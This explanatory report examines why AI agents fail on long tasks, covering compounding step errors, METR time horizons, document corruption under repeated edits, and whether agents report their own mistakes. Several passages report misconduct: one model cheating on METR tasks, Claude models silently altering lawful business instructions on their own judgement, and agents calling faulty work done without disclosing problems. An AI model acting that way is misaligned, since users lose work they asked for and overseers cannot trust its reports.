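Fable 5's scores allow a rough comparison between the archives. The model scored 57.9% on the first when Databricks gave it page images. Its gain from Genie implies that it scored about 45% on the second in Claude Code. The drop of about 13 points might mean that some of its skill did not transfer to the second archive, but the second test may also be harder.

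It is unclear how much harder V2 is than OfficeQA Pro. Databricks reports that a V2 question needs evidence from 6.7 source documents on average, compared with about two in OfficeQA Pro. But it also reports that 62.4% of OfficeQA Pro questions need four or more sources, which would make the average at least 2.9 even if every other question needed only one. The two statistics probably measure different things. The share of questions that need at least four sources increases modestly, from 62.4% in OfficeQA Pro to 74.4% in V2.

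The competition is better evidence than Genie's scores that good methods can work on an unfamiliar archive, because the teams had not seen the material before, while Databricks had. The winner also answered three more questions correctly than Genie's best configuration. But the average team scored only a few points above the four standard agents, so most of the custom-built agents showed little or no advantage. Each of the 90 questions is worth 1.1 points, so a difference of a few points could be chance.

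Parsing documents in advance appears to help on both archives, although only the first test measured its effect separately. Choosing the right version of a figure remains hard on both. Databricks reports that even the strongest systems on V2 had trouble finding the latest revised figures and reconciling values over time. An agent can learn how the Treasury marks its revisions, but another organisation may publish corrections in a footnote, a separate notice or the following year's accounts. V2 is also public now, so developers can adapt their agents to it. A firm that wants an unseen test will have to write questions about its own accounts.

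## How do small errors add up over a long task?

The budget forecast in the Databricks test needs at least 40 figures, and one outdated figure can make the answer wrong. An agent that gets each figure right 99% of the time would get all 40 right only about two-thirds of the time. Over a long enough task, even a small error rate can make failure more likely than success.

### The simplest model

Suppose a task has T steps and the agent must get every one of them right. Suppose also that it gets each step right with the same probability p, whatever happened before. This p is the step reliability. The chances multiply, as they do when an agent has to find every page of an evidence set, so the chance of completing the task is:

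success = p^T

An agent that gets each step right 99% of the time would complete a 100-step task without error only about 37% of the time (0.99^100 ≈ 0.37).

The formula also gives the reliability needed at each step, which is the target success rate raised to the power 1/T. To succeed 90% of the time over 100 steps, an agent must get each step right about 99.9% of the time. The table shows how rare errors must be.

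| Target success rate | 10 steps | 100 steps | 1,000 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1 error in 15 steps | 1 in 145 | 1 in 1,440 |
| 90% | 1 error in 95 steps | 1 in 950 | 1 in 9,500 |
| 99% | 1 error in 1,000 steps | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 100,000 |

Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) argue in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* that small gains in step reliability greatly increase the length of task an agent can complete. An agent that is 99% reliable at each step has an even chance of completing a task of 69 steps. At 99.5% reliability, it has the same chance on a task of 138 steps, and at 99.9%, on one of 693. A rise from 99% to 99.9% looks trivial on a test of single steps, but it lets the agent handle tasks ten times as long.

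The formula counts a report with one mistake and a report with fifty as equal failures. If an agent checks 200 doors separately and gets each right 99% of the time, it has a 13% chance of a perfect list. But on average two doors will be wrong, and a mistake about one door doesn't affect the others.

### Where the assumptions fail

Errors in real work are often not independent. For example, an agent that shifts the whole fire-rating column of a door schedule down a row gets nearly every door wrong. Under the formula, one error is enough to fail the task, so later errors make the report worse without lowering the success rate further. As with missed pages, when errors cluster in a few runs, more of the other runs are free of mistakes than p^T predicts.

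The success rate falls faster than the formula predicts if step reliability declines during the task, for example because the context window fills up. Suppose an agent is 99.9% reliable on each of its first 50 steps and 98% reliable on each of the next 50. A tester who measured only the first half would predict a 90% success rate over 100 steps. The actual rate would be 35%.

Some errors don't affect the final result. In the Medicare calculation, a wrong figure for the middle year left the answer unchanged. If each of an agent's 100 steps is 99% reliable but only 20 affect the result, the agent succeeds 82% of the time, compared with 37% if all 100 did.

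If an agent also notices and repairs a share c of its errors, its error rate per step drops from 1 − p to (1 − p)(1 − c). An agent with 99% reliability per step that repairs nine in ten of its errors does as well as one with 99.9% reliability that repairs none. The repairs raise the first agent's chance of success over 100 steps from 37% to 90%.

Finally, tasks differ in difficulty. Suppose half of a firm's folders contain clean files, on which the agent is 99.9% reliable per step, and half contain poor scans, on which it is 98.1% reliable. The average is 99%, so the formula predicts 37% success over 100 steps. The true figure is 53%, because the agent completes most of the clean folders. Over 500 steps, the agent succeeds 30% of the time, while the formula predicts less than 1%.

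*Beyond pass@1* (Khanal, Tao and Zhou, 2026) cites a result that shows how much real tasks vary in difficulty. In a test of customer-service tasks, GPT-4o succeeded on 61% of single attempts, and on 25% of tasks it succeeded in all eight attempts. If all the tasks had been equally hard, it would have succeeded in all eight attempts on only 2% of them.

### What happens when tasks get longer?

Khanal and colleagues built 396 tasks in software engineering, web research and document processing, and sorted them by how long a person would need. Ten open models attempted each task three times in each of two harnesses, producing 23,392 completed runs. The table shows the results in the simpler harness. Partial credit ranges from 0 to 1 and rewards an agent for each part of the task it completes.

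| Estimated human time | Up to 5 minutes | 5 to 30 minutes | 30 minutes to 2 hours | Over 2 hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full success, all tasks | 76.3% | 59.8% | 50.5% | 52.1% |
| Partial credit, software | 0.90 | 0.59 | 0.57 | 0.44 |
| Partial credit, web research | 0.80 | 0.72 | 0.59 | 0.63 |
| Partial credit, documents | 0.74 | 0.69 | 0.66 | 0.71 |

Average success rose slightly from the long to the very long tasks, with six models doing better and four doing worse. If the very long tasks simply had more steps of the same kind, average success should have fallen under p^T.

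The time a task takes a person is a poor measure of how many steps an agent needs. Document tasks that take a person 45 to 60 minutes needed four to eight tool calls, while software tasks of the same length needed 15 to 25. The document tasks needed fewer because an agent can load a whole report in one step, while a person has to read every page.

The nearly flat scores for documents are encouraging, but the tasks involved material such as data tables, written reports and policy documents. Judging by their descriptions, the tasks don't appear to have included scanned pages or drawings, where agents lose information before they start to reason.

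Khanal and colleagues say that reliability falls faster than p^T predicts. They count a long task as four short ones, so they predict a model's success rate on long tasks by raising its rate on short tasks to the fourth power. Their example is Qwen3 30B, which succeeded on 22% of long tasks against a predicted 33%. But eight of the ten models did better on long tasks than the same rule predicts. DeepSeek V3 scored 85% against a predicted 74%, and Mistral 24B scored 63% against a predicted 30%. On medium tasks, which count as two short ones, the models split more evenly above and below the prediction.

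The paper also reports that some agents fail earlier on longer tasks. GLM-4.5 Air ended 1% of its short runs and 25% of its very long runs before completing the first part of the task. Khanal and colleagues take this as a sign that mistakes compound. But an agent that fails at the first part has had little time to accumulate errors, so the result could equally mean that the very long tasks were harder from the start.

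Mittal (2026), in *How Fast Do Agents Rot?*, avoided the problem of human time by using artificial tasks with a known number of steps, such as tracking several account balances through a series of transactions or applying a series of edits to a short string. Nine models produced 10,664 runs, and a program checked every answer. The p^T form fitted best of three candidate curves in 28 of the 36 combinations of model and task. In some of the other eight, a strong model's accuracy stayed nearly perfect up to some length and then dropped suddenly.

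The task closest to following cross-references asked the agent to move along a hidden chain. It had to inspect each item to learn where the next one was, much as the door schedule leads to note 7 and note 7 leads to clause 2.4. These are the success rates of five of the models, all of them now old:

| Model | 2 links | 4 links | 8 links | 16 links |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-72B | 100% | 100% | 87% | 13% |
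| DeepSeek-V3 | 100% | 100% | 67% | 27% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 100% | 93% | 67% | 0% |
| GPT-4o mini | 100% | 100% | 20% | 7% |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 100% | 47% | 0% | 0% |

Qwen2.5-72B completed eight-link chains 87% of the time, which implies that it got each link right about 98.3% of the time. At that rate it should have completed 16-link chains about 76% of the time, but it completed only 13%. Judging by the percentages, each figure appears to come from only 15 attempts and is therefore rough, but a gap that large is unlikely to be chance. A firm that tested this model on chains of up to eight references would have had little warning of the drop.

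Within the longer runs, the share of correct steps fell from 0.58 in the first third to 0.44 in the last third. Mittal concludes that agents become more error-prone as they go, but the figures don't establish this, because agents rarely recovered from a first error. Once an account balance is wrong, later balances will often be wrong too, even if the agent does every later sum correctly. Accuracy would then fall during a run even if the chance of a new mistake stayed the same.

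Mittal's projections for other benchmarks are also unreliable. The paper predicts 42% success over eight steps from an average reliability of 0.61 per step, but 0.61^8 is about 2%.

In *The Long-Horizon Task Mirage?*, Wang, Bai and colleagues (2026) lengthened tasks in controlled ways, either adding steps that even a perfect agent could not skip or joining several tasks together. They used their test, HORIZON, to collect more than 3,100 runs by GPT-5 variants and Claude 4 models on websites, operating systems, databases and simulated robots. In each area, success dropped sharply once the tasks passed a certain length. The drop came after only a small extension for web agents, and later for operating-system and database agents.

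The p^T curve has no such breaking point. Each step removes the same share of the remaining chance of success, so the largest absolute losses come at the start. A plateau followed by a sudden drop suggests that longer tasks exceed some limit, such as how many constraints the agent can track at once. Success on short reviews therefore predicts success on long ones poorly, even with the formula.

### How does one mistake lead to the next?

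Small errors add up most simply when an agent relies on a wrong file or value in later steps without rechecking it. In one of the HORIZON examples, a database agent creates an intermediate table but fails to exclude deleted records. It uses that table for every later analysis, so all the totals are too high. In the clinic's folder, an agent that notes "stair doors: 60 minutes" while checking door 214 may apply that figure to every other stair door without opening the specification again. If the agent also edits documents, such mistakes can remain in the files.

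Failed actions can have the same effect. Another HORIZON agent issues a command that fails without an obvious error message, assumes it worked, and continues with commands that depend on it.

Earlier mistakes can also make a model more likely to produce new ones. Sinha and colleagues tested this with a task that needs no planning or outside knowledge. The model received a list of words with a number for each, and at every turn it had to look up the next words and add their numbers to a running total. Models that were almost perfect on the first turn got worse over many turns. The researchers then varied the number of wrong answers in the history and compared accuracy at the same later turn. Accuracy was lower when the history contained more wrong answers. Larger models also showed this effect, but models that reasoned before answering largely avoided it.

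A language model continues the text it receives, so a history full of mistakes makes further mistakes more likely. Some of the damage therefore comes from keeping the record of an error, even after the error itself no longer matters.

Removing the record of earlier steps can also make an agent less reliable. In Mittal's study, some runs kept the full history, while others kept a shortened version and carried the current state forward. Each doubling of the number of steps multiplied the odds of success by about 0.64 with the full history and 0.50 with the shortened one. When the model received all the steps in a single message, the figure was 0.67. Mittal infers that the number of steps does the harm, not the length of the text. The experiment shows that a shorter context is not always safer, but it does not show that every form of compaction hurts, because the shortened history was cruder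 than a good summary.

Wang and colleagues distinguish two ways in which agents lose information they once had. In the first, the harness has cut or summarised the history, so the information is no longer in the context window. For example, a web agent scrolling through a list of contributors loses the counts it saw at the top. A larger context window would help this agent. In the second, the information is still in the context window but the agent ignores it, so a larger window would not help. For example, one agent filters a shop's products to show only new ones, and much later puts a renewed item in the basket.

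The HORIZON team used a language model to sort the failures into types. Planning errors and lost or ignored information together accounted for a substantial share of the failures. The model agreed well with a human expert on 40 runs, but two experts labelling the same runs agreed less closely with each other, so the exact proportions are somewhat uncertain.

### Can an agent correct an earlier error?

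Recovery affects the formula's result the most, so it matters whether agents revise a wrong answer when they see evidence against it. Pagadala, Rao and Ganguly tested this in *Can Search Agents Correct Their Own Errors?* in November 2026. They asked four open models questions without any documents and recorded the wrong answers. They then put each wrong answer back into the conversation, either as the model's own earlier reply or as a claim by the user, and supplied passages that contained the right answer. The table shows how much accuracy changed compared with giving the models the same passages without the wrong answer.

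| Model | After the model's own confident wrong answer | When the user insists on the wrong answer |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5 35B | 0.0 points | −3.5 points |
| Gemma 4 31B | −1.1 points | −2.4 points |
| gpt-oss-120b | −2.0 points | −12.6 points |
| Nemotron 3 Nano 30B | −16.1 points | −32.9 points |

Three of the four models mostly recovered from their own errors. Nemotron repeated its confident wrong answer in 27.5% of cases, even when given the correct one. When the user pressured it, gpt-oss declined to answer more often than it agreed with the user, and a reviewer would at least notice a refusal.

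The models did much worse without the decisive passage. When they received passages on the right topic that lacked the answer, and they answered anyway, they repeated the confident error 82% of the time. An agent that has settled on 60 minutes and keeps reading about steel doors is in this position until it opens Amendment 3.

In the next experiment, the researchers let Qwen3.5 and Nemotron search for themselves, on about 25 questions each. They placed a page with the answer at the top of the first search results, but the agents opened a page with the decisive passage in only 36% to 46% of runs. Putting the passage directly into the conversation worked far better, raising accuracy by 51.0 points for Qwen3.5 and 22.4 for Nemotron compared with inserting an irrelevant passage.

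Nemotron's gain was smaller partly because it failed to stop searching. In 19 of 51 runs, it had the decisive passage from the beginning but kept searching until it reached the limit of 20 rounds, then returned no answer. A test that checked only whether the agent had the right evidence would have scored those runs as successes.

These are fairly small models, and stronger ones may recover more often. But the test was easier than a long review in one respect, because the wrong answer was a single sentence. An agent 80 steps into a project may have copied the wrong fire rating into its notes, a table and a draft letter. Even if it reads and understands the amendment, it has to remember to correct all three.

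Asking an agent to recheck its work is a weak substitute for giving it new evidence. *The Horizon Gap* (Chen, Wang and Qu, 2026), a survey of 1,547 papers on long tasks, cites research showing that models do not reliably improve their reasoning by correcting themselves without outside information. In the case of door 214, the agent's notes, the old clause and the manufacturer's data sheet all agree, so rereading them can only make the agent more confident.

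### What do METR's time horizons measure?

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, publishes the best-known measure of the length of tasks that agents can complete. Its *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines the 50% time horizon as the task length, measured in the time a human expert needs, at which an agent is expected to succeed half the time. METR estimates it by fitting a curve to each agent's success rate on many tasks. The horizon describes how difficult the work is, not how long the agent can run, and agents usually finish much faster than people.

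In *Is There a Half-Life for the Success Rates of AI Agents?* (2025), the philosopher Toby Ord proposed reading these results through the p^T model. If an agent has the same small chance of failing in each minute of human work, its success halves every time the task grows by a fixed amount, as with a radioactive substance. For a task of length t and a 50% horizon of h:

success = 0.5^(t/h)

On this reading, an agent with a 12-hour horizon would succeed 80% of the time on tasks of just under four hours, 90% of the time on tasks of about one hour and 50 minutes, and 99% of the time on tasks of about ten minutes. A firm that cannot accept the 50% failure rate at 12 hours would therefore need to give the agent much shorter tasks.

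METR does not publish a 99% horizon, which would test this prediction, because measuring one would require many more very short tasks and would be sensitive to any broken ones. The existing data fit a constant failure rate only loosely. On tasks that took people 90 minutes to three hours, close to GPT-5's 50% horizon, GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on about a third, and had mixed results on the rest. If the chance of failure depended only on length, GPT-5 would have had close to a 50% chance of success on each of those tasks.

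Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed data on 228 tasks and 26 AI systems and found another departure from Ord's formula. Under the formula, an agent that succeeds on half of the tasks that take people 30 minutes should succeed on 95% of those that take two minutes, but Fithian found the two groups almost equally hard for AI. Fithian also concludes that extending the time horizon from three minutes to 30 is much easier than extending it from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases.

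Time horizons have nevertheless grown very quickly:

| Model | When METR measured it | 50% time horizon |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 2 hours 17 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | December 2025 | About 5 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | About 12 hours |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | June 2026 | No reliable figure |
| Claude Mythos 5 | June 2026 | Too capable for the tasks to set an upper limit |

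The later figures are much less certain. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) gives a 95% confidence interval of 5.3 to 66 hours for Opus 4.6. Only five of METR's 228 tasks took people 16 hours or more, according to Metavert's *METR Benchmarking*, and METR warns that estimates above 16 hours are unreliable.

GPT-5.6 Sol raised a different problem because it cheated on some tasks. Its horizon would be about 11 hours if METR counted those runs as failures, 71 hours if it excluded them, and more than 270 hours if it counted them as successes. In June, METR (2026) ran Claude Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks and could not find an upper limit, although the model still occasionally misread subtle instructions.

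The growth rate of the time horizons seems more reliable than the individual figures. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, the pseudonymous author ErnestScribbler (2026) reanalysed the trend, allowing for uncertainty in how long the tasks take people. A systematic error in those times could move the horizons by a factor of 2.3, but the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis. It could still change if METR recruited stronger people for the harder tasks, but this possibility is untested.

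METR's first analysis, published in 2025, put the doubling time at about seven months. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarises a report in *MIT Technology Review*, puts it at four months. Doubling every four months means about eightfold growth in a year, compared with about 3.3-fold at the seven-month rate.

The latest update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), came out on 20 November 2026. It examines how well public models can do work that could speed up AI research, and adds much longer tasks and more open-ended ones. Newsroom America reports that some capabilities are still improving rapidly. Models were weaker where the work required judgement. METR's staff found none of the AI-designed evaluations useful, and the models were worse than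 people at scoring philosophical arguments.

### Is compounding a lasting limit?

Mittal argues that every model in the study must eventually fail if the task is long enough, because none reached perfect step reliability on any nontrivial task. This follows from the formula, but it gives little indication of how long the task must be. An agent with 99.9999% step reliability would still have an even chance of completing about 693,000 steps without failing, and very few professional reviews need that many.

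Others expect the limit to persist for more practical reasons. *Beyond the Leaderboard* (Albayaydh, Zhao and Flechais, 2026) reviewed 27 papers on agents' failures and found that agents that do the parts of a task well do not reliably do the whole task well. The HORIZON researchers think larger models alone are unlikely to solve the problem, because so many failures come from bad plans and forgotten constraints. They recommend better planning, checking during the task, and memory that reminds the agent of earlier constraints.

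However, time horizons grew from about two hours to about 12 in six months, which could not have happened unless agents had become more reliable, better at recovering from errors, or both. The p^T model helps explain the speed, since halving the error rate doubles the length of task an agent can complete at the same success rate. Albayaydh and colleagues also describe substantial progress on narrow coding tasks and short web tasks. On this evidence, compounding errors limit task length at any given level of reliability, but the limit rises as agents improve.

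How far this progress carries over to document review depends largely on whether an agent can notice its own mistakes. METR's tasks come mostly from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and a program can score the results. Bad code often crashes or fails a test, which gives the agent a reason to go back. METR reports that agents do worse on messier tasks and score substantially lower when testers judge the work as a whole instead of relying on an automatic check.

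A project folder gives few such signals. No tool reports an error when the agent relies on the superseded clause 2.4, or when text extraction has moved "note 7" to the wrong door. Suppose an agent makes an error in 1% of its steps and half of those errors are silent. Repairing every visible error would raise its success rate over 100 steps from 37% to 61%. The rate would rise further only if the agent made fewer silent errors or someone added checkpoints to expose them.

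## What happens to documents that a model edits repeatedly?

When an agent edits a file, its mistakes become part of the document, and whoever opens the file next will rely on them. If an agent changes a payment amount while reorganising a ledger, it may carry the wrong amount into every later version.

*LLMs Corrupt Your Documents When You Delegate* (Laban, Schnabel and Neville, 2026) measured how much of a document survives a long series of edits. Microsoft Research released the paper's test, DELEGATE-52, in April 2026. It covers 52 professional domains, including accounting, crystallography and music notation, and has 310 work environments. Each environment has a real document of 2,000 to 5,000 tokens, usually five to ten editing tasks, and some related files that the tasks don't require. The researchers had 19 models each make 20 edits in a row.

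### Splitting a ledger and merging it back

Scoring an edit normally requires a correct version to compare it with, and DELEGATE-52 has 2,125 editing tasks. Laban and colleagues avoided writing all those answers by pairing each edit with an instruction that reverses it. One of their documents is the accounting ledger of Hack Club, a non-profit organisation:

1. The model receives the ledger and splits it into separate files, one for each category of expense.
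2. In a new session, the model receives those files and merges them into one ledger in date order.
3. A program compares the merged ledger with the original.

If the model makes no mistakes, the merged ledger matches the original. The split and the merge make up one round trip, or two interactions. The next round trip starts from the merged ledger, including any damage, and uses a different edit, such as converting the amounts to euros and back. A full run has ten round trips. The model doesn't see the original again and has no memory of earlier sessions.

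Some edits would lose information even if the model carried them out perfectly. Reordering a document's sections, for example, erases the original order, so the instructions tell the model to record that order in a separate file.

The researchers wrote a scoring program for each domain. Each program breaks the document into its parts and rates the similarity of the two versions from 0 to 100. For a recipe, the ingredients and the steps each count for 40% of the score and the tips for 20%. Changing 200 grams of butter to 800 grams lowers the score, but writing 200 grams as 0.2 kilograms does not. General measures of similarity were poor substitutes for these programs. When the two versions were of similar length, GPT-5.4's ratings explained less than a quarter of the variation in the programs' scores.

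The paper's headline finding, that leading models corrupt 25% of document content, is shorthand for an average loss of 25 points. A score of 75 doesn't mean that a quarter of the text is wrong. For example, a recipe that lost all its tips would score about 80, however long the tips were.

### Scores after 20 edits

All 19 models damaged the documents, with an average loss of about 50 points. The table shows the three best models and three others.

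| Model | After 2 interactions | After 10 | After 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 96.8 | 86.6 | 80.9 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 94.2 | 79.5 | 73.1 |
| GPT-5.4 | 94.3 | 79.4 | 71.5 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 91.1 | 73.3 | 64.1 |
| GPT-5 | 91.5 | 62.1 | 48.3 |
| GPT-4o | 45.6 | 18.8 | 14.7 |

GPT-5 and Kimi K2.5 scored almost the same after one round trip but differed by 16 points at the end. A firm that tested both on a single edit would have had no reason to prefer either.

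Laban and colleagues call a model ready for a domain if it still scores at least 98 after 20 interactions. Python code was the only domain where most models were ready (17 of the 19). The best model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, was ready in 11 of the 52 domains. Models generally did better on repetitive, highly structured files than on prose. An agent's success with code is therefore a poor guide to how well it will preserve a written report when editing it.

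### A few large errors cause most of the damage

In a single run, a document typically came through several round trips almost intact and then lost 10 to 30 points or more in one. The averages make this decline look steadier than it was. Round trips that lost at least ten points, called critical errors, caused 81% of GPT-5.4's losses and 86% of Gemini 3.1 Pro's. By the end, 55% of GPT-5.4's runs and 38% of Gemini's contained at least one critical error.

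The best models did better because they made fewer of these large errors. Every model, strong or weak, lost about three to eight points a run to smaller errors. So even if a document is in good condition after five edits, someone supervising the agent has little assurance that the sixth won't damage it.

The kind of damage also changes as models improve. For the two weakest models, GPT-4o and GPT-5 Nano, missing content accounted for 70% to 73% of the loss. For Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, it accounted for 22% to 27%, and the rest was content that was present but wrong. Wrong content is harder to notice than missing content, since altering the amounts in a ledger doesn't make it shorter.

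### Why did the loss slow down?

GPT-5.4 kept 94.3% of the score in the first round trip. If it had kept the same share in all ten, as the p^T model assumes, it would have finished with 0.943^10, or about 56%. It finished with 71.5% because its loss per round trip shrank, from 5.7% in the first to 0.8% in the tenth.

One reason is that most environments have fewer than ten editing tasks, so later round trips repeat earlier ones. If the model drops the notes beside each payment when it splits a ledger, splitting the ledger again can't remove them a second time. In a separate experiment on 50 domains, Laban and colleagues compared the usual rotation of tasks with ten repetitions of a single task. GPT-5.4's final score was 66.9 with the rotation and 87.1 with the single task. (The paper's text gives 88.5 for the single task, but its table shows that score after 16 interactions, not 20.)

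Repeated tasks can't fully explain why the loss slowed, because it was already slowing before many tasks had been repeated. GPT-5.4 lost only 3.2% in the fifth round trip. Differences in difficulty between documents probably explain part of the slowdown. Hard documents are damaged early, while easy ones stay intact for longer and keep the average up. The critical errors fit this explanation. About 14% of GPT-5.4's runs had one in the first round trip. If that rate had held, 78% would have had one by the tenth, but only 55% did.

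The scoring may also have made the later losses look smaller. GPT-5.4's score fell by a total of 32.7 points in an average run, but its net loss was only 28.5 points, so some round trips must have raised the score. A partly completed edit is also usually easier to reverse, and models carried out only part of the instruction in about 20% of the edits with low or middling scores, compared with 9.5% of those with near-perfect scores.

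The loss slowed but did not stop when the researchers extended the runs to 100 interactions, and GPT-5.4's score fell to 58.7. They expect that ten or more different tasks per document would have caused more damage than the main experiment shows. If they are right, an agent that applies the same monthly update to a file is safer than one that gets a new kind of request each time.

### Larger documents, extra files and tools

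Document size had a large effect. The researchers prepared longer and shorter versions of five documents and had GPT-5.4 edit them:

| Document size in tokens | After 2 interactions | After 20 |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 97.3 | 91.4 |
| 4,000 | 94.1 | 79.0 |
| 10,000 | 90.1 | 59.9 |

Even the largest version would fill only about three to seven ordinary PDF pages. The gap between the largest and smallest versions grew from 7 points to about 32. Laban and colleagues conclude that size and the number of edits multiply each other's effects, but a constant rate of loss for each version is enough to explain the widening. If each version had kept losing the same share as in its first round trip, the gap would have grown to about 41 points.

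Removing the unneeded files raised GPT-5.4's final score from 71.5 to 77.8. It changed the score after the first round trip by only 0.4 points, so a short test would not have detected most of the harm from these files.

The researchers also gave four OpenAI models tools for reading, writing and deleting files and for running Python code. All four did worse with the tools, by an average of six points. GPT-5.4 scored 68.3 with tools and 71.5 without. The whole gap arose in the first round trip, where it scored 89.2 with tools and 94.3 without. After that, it lost slightly fewer points with tools than without.

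### Does the test exaggerate the damage?

In the main experiment, the model had to write out the full document after every edit, so it could alter lines that it had no reason to touch. Coding agents usually avoid this by replacing only the passage that needs to change. The researchers' harness had no command for replacing a passage. A model could write a program to do it, but GPT-5.4 wrote files out directly in about half of its edits.

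*PatchWrite* (2026) supports this objection. In its test on scientific manuscripts, edits confined to a short passage scored 1.00 for preserving the surrounding material, while rewriting the section scored 0.00. That test used prepared edits, so it doesn't show how well a model would choose the passage or the new wording. Rewriting can also erase a collaborator's changes, which DELEGATE-52 doesn't test because only one model works on each document. *RevGuard* (2026) describes an agent that changes a paper's title while a co-author revises another section. When the agent saves the full text it read earlier, it overwrites the co-author's revision.

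Confining the edit helps less when the task affects the whole document. Splitting a ledger into categories, for example, involves every entry, though a program could copy the entries exactly while the model only chooses each one's category.

In Microsoft Research's *Further Notes on Our Recent Research on AI Delegation and Long-Horizon Reliability* (2026), Laban and colleagues respond to discussion of their paper. They describe DELEGATE-52 as a stress test and say their simple harness does not represent commercial systems, which can limit the damage with repeated checks and specialised tools, but they give no measurement of how much these help.

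Another test shows that the harness can greatly affect results. *DocOps* (Jiang, Cao and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on 210 tasks in Word, Excel, PowerPoint and PDF files, whereas DELEGATE-52 uses plain-text documents. To pass, an agent had to make the requested change and leave specified other content intact. GPT-5.5 passed 13.8% of the tasks with a fixed set of document tools, 52.4% when it could run commands, and 67.1% in Codex with added instructions for each file type.

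So DELEGATE-52's small tool experiment is weak evidence that tools don't help. But even the best agent in DocOps failed a third of the tasks, though each task was a single job rather than a long series. Some agents broke formulas and tables or turned structured content into plain text. *WordEval* (2026), a test of editing in Word, found that the strongest of eight agent systems scored lower when it had to combine several edits in one document.

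The round trips are artificial, since people seldom ask for an edit and then its exact reversal. A low score also doesn't show whether the edit or the reversal went wrong. A real agent could keep a copy of the original and compare it with the result. The study has no human baseline, so it doesn't show how well a person would do under the same restrictions.

The method works badly when an edit destroys information. In a small extension to photographs, one task is to redraw an image in the style of Van Gogh and then restore the original. Even a perfect editor couldn't recover every detail from the painting. The best image models finished with a score of about 30, but the score is low partly because of the choice of edits.

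Round-trip tests can also miss failures. Suppose an agent changes the fire rating in clause 2.4 from 60 to 90 minutes but leaves "60 minutes" in a summary elsewhere. Reversing the edit restores the original document, so the agent would get full marks. *EditPropBench* (2026) changes a fact in a scientific manuscript and checks whether the model updates the statements that depend on it. The strongest system missed roughly 30% of the harder updates.

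Models also make unwanted changes during ordinary edits that they aren't asked to reverse. In *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language*, Abdulhai, White and colleagues (2026) asked models to correct only the grammar of essays that people had written in 2021. The models still changed the meaning significantly. The researchers compared the texts using embeddings, which respond to wording as well as meaning, so part of the shift may be stylistic.

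### Have newer models solved the problem?

DELEGATE-52 scores for the GPT-6 and Claude 5 models do not appear to be public. They would probably be higher than those of earlier models, because the scores of OpenAI's models rose from 14.7 to 71.5 in the 16 months between the tested versions of GPT-4o and GPT-5.4. Laban and colleagues suggest using the test's environments to train models. A developer that did so could raise its model's score without making the model equally reliable with other documents.

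A newer model may also change a document deliberately. *I Know Better Than You* (AlShikh, December 2026) tested 15 models on 145 lawful business requests, such as drafting agreed payment terms or a staff policy. Claude Opus 5.5 weakened or altered the instructions without disclosing it in 42.8% of cases and Claude Fable 5.2 in 29.7%, against an average of 5.8% for the other 13 models. When AlShikh challenged 65 of the Claude models' changes, the model replied in about three-quarters of cases that it had substituted its own judgement. The study tested new drafts rather than repeated edits, but a model that made such changes while editing an existing contract could alter its terms even if it copied every other word correctly.

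## Are the mistakes reported by the agent or caught by a reviewer?

The harm a mistake does depends largely on whether someone finds it before the work is used. A model that alters a payment term does little harm if it reports the change to the user, who can restore the term before anyone signs. If the architect learns in time that door 214's fire rating is 30 minutes too low, the contractor orders another door. If nobody notices until an inspection, the contractor has to tear out the installed door, and if nobody ever notices, people may have less time to escape a fire.

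Suppose, with invented prices, that a wrong finding costs £50 to correct before the order and £8,000 after installation, and that one in ten of the agent's reviews contains one. If the agent flagged every mistake before the order, corrections would cost an average of £5 per review. If it flagged none and nobody checked, they would cost £800. A reviewer who caught 60% of the mistakes before the order would reduce the average to £323, so checking is worthwhile if it costs less than £477 per review.

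If a better agent is wrong once in a hundred reviews, the same check is worth less than £48. A firm might then reasonably stop checking, even though each mistake that gets through still costs £8,000.

### Do agents report their own mistakes?

Agents rarely mentioned their mistakes in the tests behind *Browser-based office work for AI agents is solved* (8 December 2026), by Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models. The company gave agents 52 tasks in the web versions of Excel, Word and PowerPoint. The agents saw only screenshots and worked by clicking and typing. A program then checked the saved files item by item and gave partial credit.

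GPT-6 Astra, GPT-6.1 Terra and Claude Opus 5.5 each scored 98%. This score is the average credit per task, not the percentage of files without mistakes.

Artificial Analysis audited seven models and found that misreading the screen caused between 48% and 100% of the points each one lost. Five of the models, including Terra and Opus, lost no points to errors in clicking, typing or saving. A failed save often produces a warning, but a misread figure looks like any other in the finished spreadsheet.

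The instructions told the agents to finish once they believed the work was complete. Of the 400 finished attempts that lost points, 349 (87%) reported the work as done without mentioning any limitations.

When an agent warns about so few of its mistakes, the absence of a warning gives a reviewer little reassurance. Suppose 10 of 100 reviews contain a mistake, and the agent warns about 13% of the faulty ones and none of the sound ones. Nearly 99 reviews arrive without a warning, and about 9% of those are faulty, compared with 10% of all the reviews.

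Some of the 349 reports may have been right, because graders make mistakes. *How Benchmarks Mis-Score Computer-Use Agents* (Qian, 2026) audited 150 runs that five other tests had scored as failures and found that 15.3% of those verdicts were wrong. In most of these cases the grader had rejected valid work, and in the rest the task was broken. If the same share of the 400 attempts were actually correct, and the agents had reported all of those as done, the agents would still have given no warning in 85% of the remaining faulty attempts.

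In the runs that had really failed, Qian found more problems with planning and with checking results than with carrying out actions or locating things on the screen. Artificial Analysis found mostly reading errors, perhaps because its tasks were short and the leading models made few other mistakes. An agent that compared its finished file with the source might catch either kind of mistake.

### Mistakes that recur

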